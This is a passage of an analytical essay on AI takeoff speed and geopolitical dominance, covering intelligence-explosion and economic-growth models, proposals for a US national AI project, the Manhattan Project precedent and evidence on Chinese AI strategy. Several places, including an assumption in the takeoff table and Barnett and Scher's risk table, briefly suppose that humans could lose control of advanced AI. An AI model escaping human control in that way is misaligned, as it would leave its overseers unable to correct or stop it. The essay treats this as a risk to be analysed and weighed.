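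AI researchers as a group are more skeptical of very fast takeoffs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites surveys in which their median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Many of them probably hadn't studied the question closely, but the people who build takeoff models are also more likely than most to take fast takeoffs seriously.

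### How quickly can AI improve itself?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that most mathematical models leave out the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. They usually assume that AI ability A grows continuously at a rate of kAʳ, where r is now an exponent, not Chan and colleagues' measure. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite on a particular date. But labs improve AI in rounds. Researchers design a change, train a model with it and use that model to design the next change.

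Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a particular date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit in before it. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, would all fit into one year. If no round can be shorter than a month, at most 12 fit in a year, and ability stays finite however large each improvement is. It could still grow faster than any exponential. He thinks training, experiments and chip production make it very unlikely that the length of a round can approach zero.

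A lead is also worth more when generation times are shorter. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If each generation takes three months, a three-month lead is one generation of AI and a seven-month lead is just over two. If each takes one month, the same leads are three and seven generations. If each generation doubled AI's ability, cutting generation time from three months to one would increase the advantage of a seven-month lead from about fivefold to 128-fold. Ord suggests that governments might require labs to report their generation times. Washington and Beijing would each have good reason to learn the other's.

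In the path he considers plausible, progress speeds up as AI takes over research and the generation time falls. It then continues at a faster but steady exponential rate and finally levels off at some limit. If both states face the same limit, the leader's superiority in AI is temporary. A follower seven months behind reaches the limit seven months after the leader, unless the leader has used its advantage to stop it.

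In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord says he thinks an explosion is credible but that self-improvement probably won't cause one. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. He also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

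### The dispute over computing power

Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about whether AI researchers would run out of chips, since even a lab with a million of them has to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it might if small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Small experiments already do this in some cases.

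The AI Futures Project divides research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that unlimited coding ability would speed up research only about 15-fold in the project's model, because the code would have to wait for chips to run on. Better taste is more valuable because it lets researchers learn more from each experiment.

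Even so, taste alone usually doesn't cause an explosion in the model. With median assumptions, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. The model gives a 43% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an automated coder. Lifland raised this to 60% in his own forecast, partly because AI could also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

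A shortage of chips would slow the takeoff, giving the follower more time to catch up. But it would also favor the state with more chips, because each state's speed would depend on its chips, which are harder to copy than ideas. Five American labs used more than twice as many chips at the end of 2025 as ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. If this allowed an American national project to speed up tenfold and a Chinese one only fivefold, the American project would be five years of ordinary progress ahead after one year, even if both started on the same day.

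A slow takeoff can still produce a dominant state if that state keeps a large advantage in chips for years. How long it could keep that advantage depends on how fast each economy can build more chips.

### Takeoff duration and the likely outcome

The table below combines Bostrom's comparison with Kokotajlo's correction. The judgments in it are rough, and they rest on several assumptions:

- The follower starts its takeoff three to seven months after the leader and has enough chips to go through it at the same speed.
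- Neither state steals the other's models, sabotages its data centers or goes to war during the takeoff.
- The leader keeps control of its AI and doesn't slow down to make it safer.
- Superintelligence is powerful enough to overcome a rival's defenses, including its nuclear weapons. If it isn't, no takeoff speed produces a unipolar outcome.

| Takeoff duration | Follower's progress through its takeoff when the leader finishes | Outcome if acceleration is mostly private | Outcome if acceleration is mostly shared |
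|---|---|---|---|
| Three months or less | Not started, or only just starting | Unipolar | Probably unipolar, because ideas have little time to spread |
| One year | 75% with a three-month lag, 42% with a seven-month lag | Probably unipolar with a seven-month lag, uncertain with three | Probably bipolar |
| Two years | 88% or 71% | Uncertain with a seven-month lag, probably bipolar with three | Bipolar |
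| Five years or more | At least 95% or 88% | Probably bipolar | Bipolar |

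## Could the leading state outgrow its rivals?

A state that led in AI might become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy grew so much faster than the others that no coalition could match it. Today's leads are probably too short for this. With a lead of three to seven months, the United States would need its factories and robots to double in number every two to four months and would have to keep other countries from copying them.

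### How a fixed lead becomes a larger one

Tom Davidson describes this economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two countries both grow 3% a year, the larger one stays larger by the same ratio. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers. Those workers would produce more output to turn into still more workers, so growth would speed up. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

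He models accelerating growth as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the leader's output is 150 and the follower's is 100. The table compares steady growth of 3% a year with accelerating growth at k = 0.0002, where the leader starts at 3% and the follower at 2%.

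| Year | Steady growth: leader and follower | Ratio | Accelerating growth: leader and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 and 100 | 1.5 | 150 and 100 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 271 and 181 | 1.5 | 375 and 167 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 364 and 243 | 1.5 | 1,500 and 250 | 6 |
| 33 | 398 and 265 | 1.5 | 15,000 and 294 | 51 |

With accelerating growth, the follower stays about 17 years behind the leader. By year 33 the follower is slightly richer than it would have been under steady growth, but it produces only 2% of the two countries' combined output. A few months later, the leader's output becomes infinite in the equation, which must therefore stop being realistic before then.

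The ratio can also be worked out from doublings. If output doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader produces 2^(L/d) times as much. For two economies that differ only in when they start, today's AI leads would give these ratios:

| Time for output to double | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Three months | 2 | 5 |
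| One month | 8 | 128 |

Davidson estimates that factories, robots and other physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, and he thinks they could eventually double in weeks. At the initial rate, a state with a lead of a few months would have a somewhat larger economy than its rivals but would be far from dominant.

### Why the leader needs half the world economy

Trade makes it harder for a leading state to outgrow its rivals, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while growth was accelerating everywhere, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. By Davidson's reasoning, a country can outgrow the rest only if it first produces more than half of world output.

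He thinks leading in AI could raise the leading state's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73% of the total, and the same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is generous to his argument, because Britain took four centuries, started from a tiny share and never came near half.

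If the rest of the world's output stayed constant, the United States would have to triple its own to match it, which takes about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if output doubles every year. To catch up within a seven-month lead, the United States would have to double its output every 4.4 months, and within a three-month lead, every 1.9 months. If merging the American labs lengthened its lead by the full eleven months that pooled chips could provide, doubling every nine to eleven months would be enough. That is close to Davidson's estimate, but the calculation assumes that the entire economy can multiply itself, including its houses and roads.

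A coalition could start much closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. The majority is so thin that the coalition would lose it if Canada left. Members would also have reason to worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later do the same to the other 25 winners. A shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and a single government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

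No country is self-sufficient. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by Taiwan's TSMC, and an isolated United States would have to recreate their expertise. Davidson considers a case where cutting off trade reduces everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would recover in 19 months if its output then doubled every year, and in less than seven weeks if it doubled every month. He therefore thinks a determined leader might accept the temporary loss, or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

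### Can other countries copy fast enough?

Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that technology spreads to other countries. Economists call this diffusion. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which is partly why Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the United States for decades. Diffusion has already happened with AI. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

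American companies would also have strong commercial reasons to spread the technology abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could make a lot of money by showing a German manufacturer how to build better robots in its existing plants, but those robots could then build more robots in Germany. If Washington banned such sales, American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

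Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how quickly technology spreads to rivals. He argues that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Even if a country's AI systems make progress 100 times faster than usual, foreign engineers still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it. Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only if both sides have similar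 AI.

An example shows how much depends on the follower's AI. Suppose engineers without AI need two years to copy a product, and the leader is advancing at 100 times the ordinary pace:

| Follower's speed at copying | Time to copy the product | Leader's further progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human speed | Two years | 200 years of ordinary progress |
| 10 times faster | About ten weeks | 20 years |
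| 100 times faster | About a week | Two years |

Kokotajlo thinks that a follower six months behind in a very fast takeoff would be much closer to the top row than the bottom one. Davidson largely agreed, and estimated that a six-month lead could then be worth 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what happens afterward. Davidson expects software improvement to eventually run out, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new robot economy took many more years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects software improvement and the building of the robot economy to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the useful factories and robots by the time the followers' AI was good enough.

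Davidson argued that ASML could refuse a bad deal from the leader, wait six months and sell to the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around a refusal by buying ASML, hacking it or luring away its suppliers, but Davidson expected even this to take months. That delay could use up a three-month lead, but not a lead of several years.

### Space and nuclear weapons

Even a huge economic lead might be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks the leader could keep its lead by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it can only be captured in space. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's energy would keep that share even after others matched its technology.

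Claiming resources in space would make a country dominant only if it could take nearly all of them. Davidson leaves open whether it could, since a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids states to claim territory in space, though a state this powerful might ignore the treaty.

Nuclear weapons could limit the power a state gains from an economic lead, just as they could with a technological one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither country. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but answered that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons eventually. That may be true, but the leader would then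 have to prepare an attack, and the economic route was appealing because it didn't require one.

### The RAND model

Davidson's argument treats an economy as a single number. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, separates the quality of a country's AI from how widely its economy uses AI and how much computing infrastructure it has. Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc. He calls an economic advantage decisive when feedback makes it grow faster than the usual forces can erode it.

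Let x be the gap in AI capability, z the gap in deployment, h the gap in computing hardware and y the gap in income. All are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

- Capability: λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- Deployment: ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: μ·y + λh·h

A negative λ means a gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. β measures how much developers learn from having their AI in use, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI increase its use. μ measures how much of an income advantage becomes extra hardware, and τ measures how strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment.

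A small lead can grow through three mechanisms:

- In an intelligence explosion, λx is positive, so better AI widens the capability gap directly.
- In a development flywheel, wider use improves the AI, and better AI is used more widely. With enough hardware, the lead grows if βρ is greater than λx·λz.
- With a hardware moat, chips limit deployment, but the leader spends its extra income on more of them. If capital moves quickly to productive uses, the lead grows when βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ).

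The flywheel and the moat both work without an intelligence explosion. In one of Sytsma's examples, λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in three and a half years if nothing else happened. But β and ρ are both 0.9, which makes βρ 0.81, far above the threshold of 0.04, so the lead grows. In another example, AI progress has stalled. β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λx and λz are both −0.25. That makes βρ 0.005, below the threshold of 0.0625, so the lead fades.

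Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. β and ρ ranged from 0 to 1, and λx from −0.30 to 0.50. The range for μ was 0.003 to 0.1, roughly equivalent to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national output a year on AI infrastructure. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Initial head start | 100-fold gap when investment adjusts quickly | When it adjusts slowly |
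|---|---|---|
| Three months | 46% | 39% |
| Six months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Between 20% and 24% of runs returned toward equality, with no clear link to the length of the head start, though a longer head start made extreme gaps more common. In the remaining runs, the lead was unstable but hadn't reached 100-fold by year 20, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

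Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 depended on the hardware moat and two depended on the flywheel. A shorter post by Sytsma, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of ten years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion reached it in three years.

### How much the simulations prove

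The headline percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs had an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the rest. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely should therefore expect extreme dominance to be rare.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also generous to the leader. Sytsma derived it by assuming that only the leader automates AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speedup becomes a lasting gap. Each run holds λx constant for 20 years. But a follower only months behind would soon automate its own research, and the leader would no longer be the only one speeding up.

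The model also omits third countries and explicit trade between the two sides, and it assumes that AI can completely replace human labor. It further assumes that the follower doesn't copy faster as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if the follower did, some leads that grow forever in the model would instead level off at a large size.

He also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of measures against the leader's research, chips and infrastructure prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. It is unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such measures, unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace.

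### What a national project would change

A national project could provide the coordination that Davidson thinks a leader would need. Separate American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, so the manufacturers could keep most of the gains. A single project could charge monopoly prices or refuse to help foreign customers copy American products, or it could stop selling abroad altogether. It could also put its income into chips and power plants at home, even where a company would earn more by building abroad.

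However, the project's business model would matter. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson distinguished between a project that makes new products itself and one that rents its AI to other companies. The first has good reason to stop foreigners from copying its products. The second earns money from foreign customers as well as American ones, so the government would still have to restrict its sales.

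Withholding AI can also slow its use at home. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a US government order in June that covered only foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most capable models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and within hours the company had disabled the models for every customer. The interruption was too short to do much economic damage, but a permanent project that kept its best models secret would deprive domestic users of them for years.

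Under Sytsma's flywheel condition, the lead grows when βρ is greater than λxλz. If β and ρ are both 0.3, and λx and λz are both −0.2, then βρ is 0.09 and the threshold is 0.04, so the lead grows. Now suppose a secretive project halves the rate at which the capability gap closes, making λx −0.1, but also reduces commercial use so much that β and ρ fall to 0.1. The threshold falls to 0.02, but βρ falls to 0.01, so the lead shrinks. Secrecy would still help if an intelligence explosion were driving progress inside the lab, because progress would then depend much less on customers.

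The US government could try to get both benefits by letting American companies use its best models while denying them to foreigners. But products made with those models would still reach foreign markets, and thousands of companies would be harder to guard than one research site.

### Does adoption matter more than invention?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks debates about technological power pay too much attention to who invents things. In the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he summarized his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the countries that led past industrial revolutions spread technologies with many uses across their economies, but didn't necessarily monopolize the newest inventions. Spreading these technologies, in his account, took institutions that trained large numbers of people. One of his cases is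 Japan, which led in some areas of electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

On this view, pooling the country's best researchers in one project would address the wrong problem. The spread of AI to other countries erodes a country's lead, but a policy aimed at stopping it could easily hinder the spread of AI at home, which makes the country stronger.

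In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, a state that got new AI only months after the leader would have years to adopt it.

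Both arguments have good replies. Past technologies needed people to learn new skills, but an AI that can do a worker's job may also be able to reorganize the workplace and train the staff. A country might then need far fewer skilled people to adopt AI than it needed to adopt computers. Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee equality, because deployment is one of the things that can compound in Sytsma's model. A country that adopted AI faster for many years could pull away even if its rival's models were just as good.

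It is uncertain which country that would be. Sytsma's post suggests that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. Chow (2026), in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’*, reports a similar argument from a University of Hong Kong academic, who thinks China's strengths in energy and industrial applications could erode the American lead. But Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, found that China had been slow to adopt other information technologies and was worse at spreading AI through its economy than its reputation suggested. Ding's evidence predates the rapid spread of Chinese open-weight models, which may have made adoption easier.

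Ding's argument is strongest for rivalries that last decades, because he studied industrial revolutions that took that long. It applies less well to military uses, where a government can adopt a new system without waiting for the rest of the economy. To break into foreign networks, for example, an intelligence agency needs a good model, enough chips and a small trained staff.

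## Would the rival state build its own project?

If the United States merged its labs, China would probably put more money and state direction into its own AI. Beijing might also merge its labs, but that is much less certain. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union built its own, but made it a top priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

### Why a defensive project can look like an attack

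The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Governments can't be sure of each other's intentions, so they judge a rival by what it could do. If one state arms out of fear, its neighbor can't tell that the weapons are for defense, so it arms too. Both can end up poorer and less safe even if neither wanted to attack.

Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A neighbor can ignore a fortress because it can't be used to invade, but can't tell whether a bomber fleet is meant to deter an attack or start one.

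AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a spy exploit them. And if the first state with superintelligence could disarm the rest, a government that waited to learn its rival's intentions might wait too long. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead from the same evidence.

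Suppose the US government merged the country's AI labs to stop theft and give researchers time for safety tests. Chinese intelligence would see leading engineers moving to guarded sites, far fewer research papers being published, and generals becoming interested in the work. A weapons program would look much the same. American officials could explain that they only wanted safety, but the Chinese government couldn't verify this, and a later president could change the project's purpose.

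Even a slight suspicion that the American project is a bid for dominance might lead China to build its own. Let q be the probability Beijing assigns to such a bid, L China's loss from it, b the share of that loss a Chinese project would prevent, and C the project's cost. Building it is worthwhile if q is greater than C/(bL). If L is 20 times C and the project would prevent half the loss, the threshold is 10%. If a chip shortage meant it would prevent only a tenth, the threshold would be 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Beijing's response depends on how much its own project could achieve as well as on how much it fears the American one.

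### Two assessments of an American merger

In a Forethought research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think that merging Western AI projects into one would probably intensify the race between the United States and China. They expect China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal American models. China might also merge its own labs more quickly and efficiently than the United States, which would shrink the American lead.

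This is only their best guess. When they consider the effects separately, they call the overall effect on racing unclear. They say they could be wrong if China sped up less than the United States, either because it lacked the chips to compete or because the American merger went surprisingly well. The American lead would then grow, and Washington would have less reason to rush.

Neither condition clearly holds today. China has fewer than half as many AI chips as the five largest American developers, but Moonshot still came within about three months of the best public American models. Electricity is unlikely to hold China back. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. It is also unclear whether a merger would be unusually efficient,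 because pooling chips would add at most about eleven months to the American lead, and only once.

The US National Project that Barnett and Scher describe would be more provocative, because the United States would seek unilateral control of AI worldwide and try to stop other countries from advancing. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a global halt to frontier AI. They expect the project to alarm other nations, especially if officials called it a Manhattan Project. China might join the race or threaten sabotage, and Russia might threaten nuclear war.

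They rated the risks of this project against those of leaving AI to lightly regulated companies:

| Risk | Lightly regulated companies | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or other malicious users cause a catastrophe | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or another harmful order | Medium | High |

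The ratings are judgments and don't come from a model. They show that Barnett and Scher think the benefit of a merger is keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. The risk of losing control stays high because the project is still racing, now against foreign governments. But the project they describe aims to dominate, and a merger that aimed only to make American AI safer and more secure might provoke Beijing less, if Beijing believed that was the aim.

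Even advice on running such a project carefully includes preparing for a hostile reaction. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a special division to track rivals' progress and plan for threats of military action. If the project gains a decisive advantage, she wants its leaders to find a way to use it that is nonviolent, respects other states' sovereignty and provokes no retaliation. She admits this may be impossible, in which case she says they should put diplomacy first.

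### How the bomb project began and spread

The Manhattan Project grew out of refugee scientists' mistaken fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, but by early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The US Army took over the American effort that summer, so the project became a huge industrial program after its main competitor had more or less dropped out.

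In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos soon afterward because he thought the project had lost its purpose. Almost everyone else stayed, since the project had its own momentum by then and the war with Japan gave it another target.

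Soviet scientists noticed the American effort partly because of its secrecy. In April 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and he inferred that those countries were working on a bomb. Soviet spies supplied more direct evidence. Stalin restarted uranium research that autumn, and in 1943 Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory. But the program stayed small because the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and its leaders doubted both the science and the spies.

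At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, who already knew about the project, seemed barely interested. His priorities changed after Hiroshima, and two weeks later, on August 20, he put the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a special committee with almost unlimited resources. Stalin reportedly told Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, that the bomb had destroyed the balance of power. By 1950, according to a CIA estimate, at least 330,000 people were working on the Soviet program, most of them in mining.

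The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. That summer the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Less than a decade after overestimating Germany's bomb project, Washington had underestimated the Soviet one.

The history of the atomic bomb supports the claim that one national project can provoke another, but only if the rival believes the technology will work soon enough to matter. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project for about three years and did little. He built a comparable program only after the bomb had been shown to work and the war was over. Germany, which knew little about the American effort and didn't expect a usable bomb soon, never built a comparable program.

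### Why four years of monopoly did not bring dominance

The United States was the only nuclear power for just over four years, but for most of that time it had few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them, all based in New Mexico.

The stockpile reached about 170 bombs in 1949. That spring, a military committee that studied the war plans estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It did not expect the attack to bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

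Politics also held the United States back. The public wanted its soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947. Truman thought the bomb should be used only in extreme circumstances. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States supplied the city by air. It also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons.

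The United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense during its nuclear monopoly, because it lacked the means to dominate the world. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe. The rivalry intensified after the monopoly ended, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

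The American nuclear stockpile grew 19-fold in the three years to mid-1949, which is fast for a weapons industry but slow compared with some projections for AI. In the accelerating takeoff that Chan and colleagues modeled, a seven-month lead becomes a 69-fold advantage in software within 15 months. The leader could also copy a new model onto every suitable chip it owned within days. The failure of America's four-year nuclear monopoly to produce lasting dominance is therefore poor evidence that a lead in a fast AI takeoff would also fail to produce it.

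China is also much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1945. Stalin had to find uranium, build reactors and train a workforce. China already has several labs that train strong models, so if the United States merged its labs, China could respond mainly by giving its own more chips and tighter instructions. In this respect, the Soviet precedent probably overstates how long the rival would take to respond.

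Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, expects self-improving AI to arrive without a clear moment like the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945. If progress were gradual, Beijing might never get a shock like the one that moved Stalin to act after Hiroshima. But it also couldn't be sure when the danger had passed, so it might start its own project as a precaution.

Triolo also reports an objection from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who points out that his company's chips, unlike atomic bombs, run video games and medical scanners and are something he recommends to his family. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but the point is sound. China would want more AI even if it didn't fear American power, so an increase in Chinese spending after a merger wouldn't prove that the merger had caused it.

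### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They write that, at least in public, China neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organizations linked to the United States.

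China's main planning documents mostly fit this view. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is about using AI throughout the economy, partly to offset an aging population. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The article grew out of joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not fully independent support for the paper's conclusion.

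China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, by VandeHei's count, but includes only a short phrase about exploring paths to what English translations often call AGI. An online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, raised doubts even about that phrase, since the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal.

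Xi Jinping has compared AI to the industrial revolution and the early internet, according to TechRadar. Those technologies changed the balance of power over decades, and no country won by finishing first. The Party's most immediate fear seems to be for its own survival. In September 2026, the head of China's spy agency, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and could threaten its political system.

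Some Chinese voices treat superintelligence as a serious danger. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to the blogger jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view.

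Public statements like these are fairly weak evidence. A country that is behind has good reason to praise caution and cooperation, since a slower race would help it catch up. The *Qiushi* article could also encourage either caution or racing, because an official who believes an intelligence explosion is possible has new reason to fear both AI itself and the Americans getting there first.

### The case that China is already racing

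The best evidence against Rendall and his co-authors comes from Chinese speeches and spending programs. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, traces the goal of building general AI to a 2017 plan that included research on it. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI was a key lever in global technological competition. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

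China's national and local governments have since put public money into AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power from several clouds, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province offered subsidies worth millions of dollars to winning projects in a national competition, and Shanghai started its own AGI program in 2025.

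*Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, goes further. It describes the two countries as racing to build AGI, a goal it attributes to China's national government as well as to companies such as DeepSeek.

Chinese executives are also becoming more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a plain idea. His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

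This is good evidence that China wants general AI, but much weaker evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence to dominate the world. The money went to many cities and institutes rather than to one project, and some of it supports a different idea of AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AI must learn to act in the physical world. Jamestown also reads the AI+ plan as a commitment to "applied AGI", though the plan doesn't use the term.

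Beijing's inaction may be more informative. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state project would need. Investment has also been modest. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Low investment could reflect a shortage of money and chips as much as a lack of interest. But a shortage is a weaker explanation for the failure to pool chips, because a country with few chips has more to gain from pooling them.

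A secret Chinese project remains possible, but Chinese labs are still publishing, unlike the physicists whose silence Flyorov noticed. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Shanghai conference, lab leaders said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced ones. Such restrictions would be an early warning of a secret project, though a government might also impose them for purely commercial reasons.

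So Rendall and his co-authors are probably right about China today, but they warn that Beijing could feel compelled to race if it came to believe the Americans were already racing.

### How each side reads the other

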